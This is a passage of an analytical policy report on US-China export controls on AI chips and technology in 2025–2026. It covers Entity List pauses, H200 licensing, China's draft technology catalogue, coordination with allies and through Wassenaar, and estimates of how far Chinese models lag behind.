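The truce did not stop every new restriction. In June 2026, after Washington expanded a list of companies it links to China's military, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten US companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. MOFCOM said it was responding to the US move.

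### The pause in Entity List additions

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher. It kept adding them for most of 2025, and Miller & Chevalier (2026) count 82 additions in March, 32 in September and 29 in October. The additions then stopped. CSIS called the gap the longest since 2008 and, as of 26 June 2026, counted it at more than eight months. It continued into July.

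A list of names becomes outdated if nobody maintains it. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name, and BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and again in 2024. The Affiliates Rule would have reduced this problem for subsidiaries, but BIS had suspended it as well. For most of 2026, a listed Chinese company could set up a subsidiary abroad with little risk that BIS would add the subsidiary to the list.

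In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A committee of several departments had approved the listings in 2025, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), which relays the report. The Miami Herald reports that BIS told Reuters it used many tools every day, including the Entity List. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology.

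The pause ended by 23 November 2026, when BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the suspected diversion of advanced chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). If BIS listed nobody between July and then, the gap lasted 411 days. At its earlier pace, BIS would have made about twelve rounds of additions in that time.

Six of the seven were Megaspeed companies or businesses connected to them. The seventh was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Corporate records show that Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance in June 2024, and customs records show that Megaspeed started importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit on rented computing power. Renting it was generally legal at the time. Alibaba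 said that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and that it would challenge the listing.

The seven names also show what BIS lost by suspending the Affiliates Rule. BIS had to list Swiftdata, which owns Megaspeed, alongside three Megaspeed companies and their Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. Under the suspended rule, listing Swiftdata would have covered any of these companies in which it owned at least half. The rule would not have covered Apex, though, because Alibaba was not on the list.

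### The H200 and the chips China kept out

The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025, five weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China. The published terms of the truce did not include the H200. As with the H20, the US government wanted a share of the proceeds.

BIS set the licensing terms in January 2026. It would consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside both limits:

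| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The exporter also had to show that sales to China would not cause shortages for American customers. For any given product, it could ship no more than half as much computing power to China as it had shipped to customers in the United States, or one H200 for every two sold at home. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.

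The testing requirement also helped the government collect its share without an export tax, which the H20 arrangement had resembled. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China now had to enter the United States for testing, and the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff when it arrived.

Nvidia still needed China's permission to sell the H200 there. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the chip in, and two weeks later that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent approval to buy more than 400,000 of them. That is nearly three times the median estimate for AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. But on 25 February Nvidia told investors that it had earned no revenue from the H200 in China. Washington had approved small quantities, and the company did not know whether Beijing would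 allow any imports.

Six weeks after the new licensing terms, Nvidia had recorded no H200 sales to China. That early figure does not show how many chips China admitted later in the year, but it makes permission to sell the H200 look like an odd concession to Beijing. Chinese officials had their own reason to keep the chips out, because every H200 a Chinese company bought was a sale that Huawei or another domestic manufacturer might have made.

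### TikTok and China's technology catalogue

China's rare earth rules cover physical goods and the methods for producing them. China also controls technology more generally through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited section and need a licence to export those in the restricted section.

The best-known example of China using the catalogue to respond to a particular event involved TikTok. Trump was pressing ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to sell TikTok's American business, and on 6 August 2020 he signed an order against the company. On 28 August, 22 days later, MOFCOM added "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis" to the restricted section, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. This description fit the algorithm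 that chooses which videos TikTok's users see. ByteDance could still have sold the app, but it would have needed Beijing's approval to include the algorithm, the app's most valuable part.

ByteDance did not complete a sale in 2020, and President Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021. The algorithm remained an obstacle to a deal for years. When ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's US business to a joint venture in January 2026, it licensed the algorithm instead of selling it.

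MOFCOM has also used the catalogue to loosen controls. A revision published in December 2023 removed 34 technologies and added four, which reduced the total from 164 to 134, according to Covington (2023).

### The draft of 16 October 2026

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Fourteen would become prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

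The strictest AI entries depend on a system's training data or who will use it, while the restricted ones depend more on size and ability. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) puts the threshold for models at 2 trillion parameters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) also covers the entries for chip design.

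| Proposed treatment | AI examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents for national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure |
| Restricted | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities; design technology for AI chips with side-by-side or stacked parts |
| Eligible for easier licensing | Exports of open-source AI; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; chip production in foreign factories |
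| Outside the controls | Use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface; small models on a user's device; technology that is already public |

Chan notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has far fewer, at 671 billion. A threshold based on parameter count is easy to check but can miss an efficient model, such as Z.AI's GLM-5.4, so a developer could end up below it without giving up much ability.

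The draft treats remote use very differently than Washington's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did. Under the draft, a foreign company could keep sending questions to a Chinese model over the internet, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to install that model on the customer's own servers. This would let Chinese AI companies keep most of their foreign users while MOFCOM monitors where the technology goes.

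The draft is less clear about open-weight releases. Weights already published would be outside the controls, so anyone could still copy Kimi K3's. But the draft offers easier licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a developer may need permission before publishing a restricted model for the first time. If MOFCOM applies it that way, Beijing could stop a release before anyone downloads the weights. US regulations have generally left such decisions to the developer.

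The ministries took comments until 15 November, but from 16 October exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies on MOFCOM's online system. This covered sales, licences and changes of control, as well as exports that had begun but not finished. MOFCOM therefore started learning who was sending these technologies abroad before it had decided which exports to stop. BIS could get similar information from an interim final rule, but companies would have to comply with the controls at the same time.

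There was no sign of a final list by early December 2026. MOFCOM took a year to finalise the draft it published in December 2022. It published a smaller revision on 2 January 2025, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains, and put the new controls into force that July. At a similar pace, MOFCOM would publish the final version of the 2026 draft between late April and October 2027.

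### Routine management or an answer to Washington?

MOFCOM describes the draft as a regular part of managing technology trade. It points out that it has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001 and says the changes are not aimed at any country. Its stated reasons include preventing misuse, such as AI systems that write malicious software on their own.

Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the move could be seen as an answer to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies. Cui told the state-run Global Times that the catalogue is consistent with international rules, and complained that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. He said regular updates could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies.

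No single event in 2026 explains the draft as neatly as the TikTok order explains the change of August 2020. Seventeen of the 40 additions concern solar power and biomedicine, where China's commercial lead is a more natural explanation than US chip controls. Chan notes that the draft also came while the two governments were setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

China had been preparing the AI entries since at least the summer. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). AsiaOne also says that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing. That would give China the same reason to control powerful models as the United States had in June, whether or not China wanted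 to retaliate. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that industry representatives warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for Chinese companies to compete abroad.

Beijing says the draft targets no country, which is probably true of the text, since its entries apply to every destination. But US policy still seems to have influenced the draft. China began treating its AI as worth withholding after Washington had withheld chips for four years, and a licensing system gives China something new to trade in the next negotiation.

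### Does the threat of retaliation limit Washington?

CSIS warned in its paper on the export control "arms race" that a tit-for-tat cycle could keep expanding the controls indefinitely. Washington instead held back after October 2025, which looked more like deterrence. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule twice and left more than 100 approved listings unpublished. Lutnick's reported resistance to listing Megaspeed fits this pattern.

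China's controls suit this kind of pressure because they can do damage quickly. A car factory that runs out of magnets may have to stop within weeks. But a Chinese AI company that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones, and the damage shows up months later as a slower or weaker model.

But the administration had other reasons to loosen controls. It stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, five months before MOFCOM's worldwide rare earth controls, and it wanted a share of the money from H20 and H200 sales. Officials who favoured selling chips to China may have needed little pressure from Beijing to loosen the controls.

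The strongest evidence that Washington can still act is the chip rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, a week after the two governments extended the truce. The rule threatens computing power that China's leading AI companies depend on. A week later Washington listed an Alibaba subsidiary, and the next day China still extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the two governments may have agreed on it in the September talks, in which case it is weak evidence of how Beijing viewed the new measures.

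The details of those measures suggest officials were still being careful. BIS left itself room to grant licences under the chip rule. The seven companies listed on 23 November were all in Southeast Asia and did not include DeepSeek or CXMT. The Megaspeed scandal had also made it politically risky to do nothing.

Retaliation therefore seems to have limited which Chinese companies BIS was willing to name, and when, more than it limited BIS's ability to restrict chips. China can still respond to the November rule without writing new controls, by letting its suspension of the rare earth rules expire in January 2027. That is weeks before the 17 February deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences.

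## Can allies and international regimes change as fast as one government?

Much of what Washington wants to withhold from China comes from other countries. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Japan makes a large share of the other equipment in a chip factory, and Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors. The foreign direct product rules let BIS claim authority over many of these goods, but that authority is much easier to enforce when the governments of the producing countries also control the goods. Allies have taken anywhere from two days to more than three years to adopt their own controls.

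### How the Wassenaar Arrangement adds an item

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main forum in which governments agree on which dual-use goods to control. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, Russia, and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Taiwan are not members.

A member that wants a new entry proposes it early in the year. National experts then debate the technical limits, and the members adopt the change at their December meeting in Vienna if no member objects. The arrangement has no legal force of its own, so each government has to write the entry into its own law and decides its own licence applications.

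That last step can take most of a year. According to AEB's *Check your material master*, the EU list that included the changes agreed in December 2025 took effect on 20 November 2026. That was 351 days after the meeting closed. A proposal can therefore take nearly two years to apply to European exporters, even when every member supports it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement needs every member's consent to add a control, and Russia, a member, often withholds it. The arrangement's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, had 17 Western-aligned members and excluded the Soviet Union, its main target. When those countries designed a successor in the 1990s, one of their aims was to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the high-technology market, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* recounts. Russia joined, and the consensus rule gave it a veto. It has used that veto against new dual-use entries since 2022, according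 to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still manage small changes. In the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the Japanese chair reported updates to entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors. He did not mention AI chips or quantum computers. The next meeting was due in December 2026.

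### Thirty-nine economies against Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and its allies worked outside Wassenaar. BIS issued its new rules that day. On 25 February, the EU banned exports of dual-use goods and other advanced technology, effective the next day. Japan enforced its controls on chips and other goods from 18 March. The coalition eventually grew to 39 economies, including South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan.

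Allied governments could move this fast partly because American officials had spent the winter discussing sanctions with them while Russian troops gathered at the border. Many of the goods were also already on control lists, so governments only had to change how they treated one destination.

BIS also gave allies an incentive to match its controls. Its new foreign direct product rules exempted countries that adopted substantially similar ones, and thirty-two countries had the exemption from the first day. A German or Japanese company would need permission to sell to Russia either way, but the exemption let its own government grant that permission instead of BIS.

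Ordinary commercial chips were a harder problem. Ukrainian and Western investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones kept finding them, and many had never been on a control list. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a Common High Priority List, which had 50 entries by February 2024. It uses the six-digit customs codes found on shipping documents, so a bank or customs officer can search for suspicious trade without knowing a chip's specifications. The top tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits.

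### What Russia could still buy

Russia imported about $2.5 billion of semiconductor technology in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021, according to the Kyiv School of Economics, which worked from trade records. In mid-2022 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said that global chip exports to Russia were down by about 90 per cent, but she was describing the first few months of the controls, before traders had found new routes.

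Most of those routes ran through places outside the coalition. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei examined Russian customs records for large shipments of American chips between the invasion and the end of 2022, and found that three-quarters had come from Hong Kong or mainland China. Kazakhstan's sales of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg.

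The controls did make these goods more expensive. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other buyers. The Kyiv researchers estimated that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were worth only 10 per cent less than before the invasion. If the whole Finnish price rise applied to those goods, Russia was getting about half as many of them:

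0.90 / 1.87 ≈ 0.48

That probably overstates the effect of the controls. Some of the price rise came after 2023, and a higher average price can also mean that Russia was buying better goods.

The Russian case is an imperfect guide to AI because the chips involved are different. A missile needs a modest number of cheap chips that factories make by the million, while a Chinese AI laboratory needs thousands of expensive processors that very few companies can design or make. A coalition should find these processors easier to withhold, although smugglers of Nvidia chips have used the same sort of intermediaries as Russia has.

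Western governments have also coordinated less since the early months of the war in Ukraine. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, reports that efforts to align their arms embargoes on Russia weakened in 2025 because US policy changed.

### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

No invasion prompted the October 2022 chip rules, and BIS issued them before the Netherlands and Japan, the allies that mattered most, had agreed to match them. American chip toolmakers lost Chinese customers that their Dutch and Japanese rivals could still serve. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in late January 2023.

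Japan then announced in March that it would add 23 types of chip-making equipment to its control list, and it began requiring licences on 23 July. The Dutch government told parliament of its plans in March and required licences from 1 September for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. Neither government named China in its rule.

| Event | Who responded | In force | Time taken |
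|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | United States | 24 February 2022 | Under a day |
| | EU | 26 February 2022 | 2 days |
| | Japan | 18 March 2022 | 22 days |
| US chip rules, 7 October 2022 | Japan | 23 July 2023 | 289 days |
| | Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | 329 days |
| | EU common list | 15 November 2025 | 1,135 days |

Chinese factories had most of a year to buy machines before the new controls took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was filling older orders, largely for less advanced machines, so fear of the controls explains only part of the increase. The Netherlands extended its controls to two older DUV models in September 2024 and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

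### Working around the veto

In 2024 several governments began publishing matching control lists without waiting for Wassenaar. Britain and France added quantum computers and related equipment to theirs that spring. BIS followed on 6 September with a rule on quantum technology, chip-making equipment and the most advanced transistors, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. It had earlier offered a similar exemption to countries that matched its controls on Russia.

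These lists do not need Russia's consent, but they left gaps inside the EU, where goods move freely between countries that had different controls. The Commission warned of a "patchwork" of controls in the single market in a January 2024 white paper, according to its slides, *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. That May, EU ministers promised to work on adding controls that Russia had blocked to EU law, as Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported.

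The Commission found that it did not need a new law. It can already amend the common EU list, but only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes, and only if neither the Council nor the European Parliament objects. Russia could stop Wassenaar from adopting an entry, but the other members could still commit themselves to it. On 23 May 2025 the EU's governments told the Commission that they had all made such commitments, and the European Commission (2025) explained in a memorandum that these were enough to amend the EU list, even for items "not yet" on Wassenaar's own list.

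The resulting law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), took effect on 15 November 2025, 176 days after the governments' message. Britain adopted similar entries a month later. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion.

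The new list covers quantum computers, the cooling systems they need, and DUV machines that can align one layer of a chip on another to within 1.5 nanometres, the limit the Netherlands had set alone in 2023. China can no longer treat that limit as a purely Dutch decision, which gives the Netherlands some protection from retaliation. The two older models that the Dutch added in 2024 align layers less precisely and fall outside the 2025 entry.

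The list also has an entry for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The main American threshold is 4,800, so Nvidia's A100, at 4,992, falls between the two. The difference matters little in practice for now because Europe makes few such chips.

The Commission used the same method again on 14 September 2026, when it announced an update that added more equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes the two-month period for objections that followed, after which the list took effect on 20 November. The EU can now add an item that Russia opposes, but only if all its own governments agree, and the process still takes months.

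### What one EU country can do alone

A member state can act faster by itself. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation works much like an is-informed letter. A national authority can require authorisation for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, for military use. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. Some governments, including those of Flanders and Wallonia, also require authorisation when the exporter only has "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses, according to the European Commission (2026).

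This catch-all clause is easier to apply to Russia than to China. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, which is doubtful as an arms embargo under the regulation's definition. Each authority also writes only to exporters in its own country, so a Chinese buyer refused in one country can try a supplier in another.

Articles 9 and 10 address that problem. A government can publish its own list of items on public security grounds, and other member states can then require authorisation for exports of the same items. The Commission published its latest compilation of these lists in July 2026, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports. Since April 2025, the Commission has recommended that governments coordinate before adopting such lists.

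The European Commission began evaluating the whole EU dual-use regulation in June 2026, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). European governments have a lot of trade to protect. In 2024 they authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports and refused 487 transactions. China was the largest destination, with a quarter of the value.

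### The June 2026 letter, seen from allied capitals

The US government did not need its allies' agreement to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, and it gave allies no notice. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites similar reactions from Jordan Bardella, on the far right, who called AI a question of national sovereignty, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, who spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch".

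Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks this charge is wrong. In his view, officials used an unsuitable legal tool to carry out a disputed security measure. They reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and seemed content when that happened. Export control law was the quickest way to make Anthropic act, and it applies to foreigners. Emergency sanctions law would have required the President to declare an emergency over a threat from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for ordering companies to produce things, and no American agency can recall an AI model as it might recall a drug.

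He still finds nationality a strange way to screen for security risks, because the order denied the models to a French or British specialist protecting a power grid but did not address an American criminal.

Christakis's explanation is persuasive for the letter of 12 June but fits the letter of 26 June less well, because in the second letter Lutnick let listed American organisations return to Mythos 5 while allied ones without an exemption had to wait. Motive also matters little to a French bank deciding which model to build on. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and that one government withdrew the technology from everyone at short notice.

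### GPS, Galileo and the cost of a substitute

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the allies' position with that of countries that relied on GPS for satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Allies have already experienced an AI cut-off, though it lasted only 19 days.

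The comparison with GPS explains why allies want a substitute better than it predicts whether they will get one. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, more than 16 years after the United States stopped degrading GPS. It was still useful despite the delay because a navigation system has a fairly fixed job. A leading AI model is soon overtaken, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

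The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. Europe would also have to import the chips, which would leave it exposed to the older kind of export control.

Partners may settle for weaker technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that countries in the middle group of the 2025 chip rule would try to build adequate "mid-tier" technology of their own and use open models more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost a small state tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They suggest keeping copies of the weights because Washington or Beijing might restrict access to later versions.

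James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, shares Graylin and Rosenwasser's fear that customers will turn to Chinese models, and does not expect them to choose European ones. If he is right, sudden denial differs from the GPS case because the allies would trade dependence on Washington for some dependence on Beijing.

Before June, most governments that wanted national AI were still buying American technology. In an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 per cent of the projects tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

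## How well do controls hold up after a shock, and how is that measured?

A rule's date and text show how quickly a government reacted and what it restricted, but not how far the rule set its target back. To estimate that, researchers compare the best Chinese and American models and count each side's chips. Economists have also studied what happened to companies that lost a customer or a supplier. The results often seem to conflict, and a simple model helps explain why.

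### A simple model of delay

The model is only an illustration. Suppose a leading developer has just used all its computing power to train a model with some new capability, and a rival under export controls has 1/r as much. Researchers keep finding better methods, so the computing power needed for that capability halves every d months, and the rival learns the methods as soon as the leader does. After t months the rival needs only 2^(−t/d) of the original amount. It can train the model once that fraction falls to 1/r, which takes

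delay = d × log2(r)

A rival with an eighth of the leader's computing power must wait until the computing power needed for the same result has halved three times. If each halving takes eight months, the pace RAND gave when it discussed DeepSeek, the delay is 24 months. If each takes four months, the delay is 12 months. Faster progress would therefore cut the delay in half even if the rules stayed the same and the rival got no more chips.

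The logarithm also limits how much delay a stricter rule can add. If officials cut the rival's computing power in half again, from an eighth to a sixteenth, the delay would grow by eight months at the slower pace and only four at the faster one.

In practice both sides keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, so its computing power roughly doubled every six months. If the leader and the rival both double theirs every g months, the rival catches up with the old capability sooner:

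delay = log2(r) / (1/d + 1/g)

| Computing power needed halves every | Each side's computing power | Delay for a rival with one-eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Constant | 24 months |
| 4 months | Constant | 12 months |
| 8 months | Doubles every 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | Doubles every 6 months | 7 months |

The rival has the same eightfold disadvantage in every row, so a shrinking gap, when measured in months, may mean only that the whole field has sped up.

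### What the leader gains

The model follows one fixed capability and leaves out what the leader does next. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the "access effect" of greater efficiency, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from the "performance effect", which lets every developer, including the leader, get more from the same budget. The leader will probably have moved beyond the fixed capability by the time the rival reaches it.

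In their notation, a developer that invests i dollars in training gets a performance of

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the operations needed for that accuracy about every nine months, while the operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years.

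A developer barred by export controls from buying new chips still benefits from published algorithms but gains little from cheaper hardware. If better algorithms and cheaper hardware together halve the cost of a fixed result about every six and a half months, and algorithms alone halve it about every nine, then a complete ban on new chips would leave the developer with most of the gain in efficiency.

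Pilz and colleagues describe two conditions that affect the leader's advantage. If a task has a performance ceiling, the leader gains little from further progress and the others catch up. For example, computers could read handwritten digits almost perfectly by the early 2000s, so a lead in that task is now worth very little. The other condition favours the leader: top developers have become more secretive, so rivals may learn about a new method late. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

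### How far behind are Chinese models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, counting back from the release of a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale.

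| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days (about three months) behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then.

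The measured lag also depends on the choice of start date and index. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counted from then, the lag was 52 days. On that date, another Artificial Analysis score put Kimi two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Raschka treats as its equal, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka warns that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is larger.

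Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are mostly longer for hacking than for general ability. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For general ability, Epoch AI reported in May that the lag had averaged four months since January.

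CAISI, the US government's testers, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, lagged less in hacking than in general ability. They rated its general ability as similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and its hacking ability as similar to that of one from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

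Analysts disagree even about the trend. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on an Artificial Analysis index, found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, then narrowed to between two and three and a half months. Both may be right about that winter, since one release can close much of a gap, but they disagree about what happened afterwards. Using the same tests for several years also makes the trend harder to measure, because tests that have become too easy no longer separate the best models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* addresses this by dividing the history into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each.

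A lag in months also doesn't show the size of the difference in ability. Epoch AI's May estimate put the average lag at four months, which equalled eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, yet it did far worse than the leading closed models in the July hacking tests.

### China's share of computing power

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that Anthropic could probably use more than 1 million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI had 1.7 million.

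These estimates express every chip in H100 equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. This measure is better suited to training models than to running them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100s, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running a finished model because of its high memory bandwidth.

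A larger omission is rented computing power, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts under the cloud company that owns the chips. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so the estimate in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, ranges from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022.

That range is wide enough to change the answer. If Chinese companies own 1 million of the 20 million, everyone else has 19 times as much. The table below adds the rented chips and uses the resulting ratios in the first version of the delay model, with a halving every eight months.

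| Chips available to Chinese companies | Rest of the world's advantage | Delay in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Owned only, 1 million | 19 times | 34 months |
| With the low rental figure, 1.67 million | 11 times | 28 months |
| With the high rental figure, 10 million | None | None |

Treating each side as a single developer is crude, and the high figure is an upper bound. Still, measuring how scarce computing power is for Chinese developers requires knowing how much they rent.

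The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide some evidence. Moonshot has forecast that the time between its releases could double without overseas chips. If each release takes a fixed amount of computing, this implies that the company gets about half its computing supply abroad. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, The Business Times reports, and data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. A few weeks of prices are not enough to separate the rule's effect from other changes in demand.

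### Huawei's output

Huawei cannot replace much of what the controls block. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the company would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made memory, the share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

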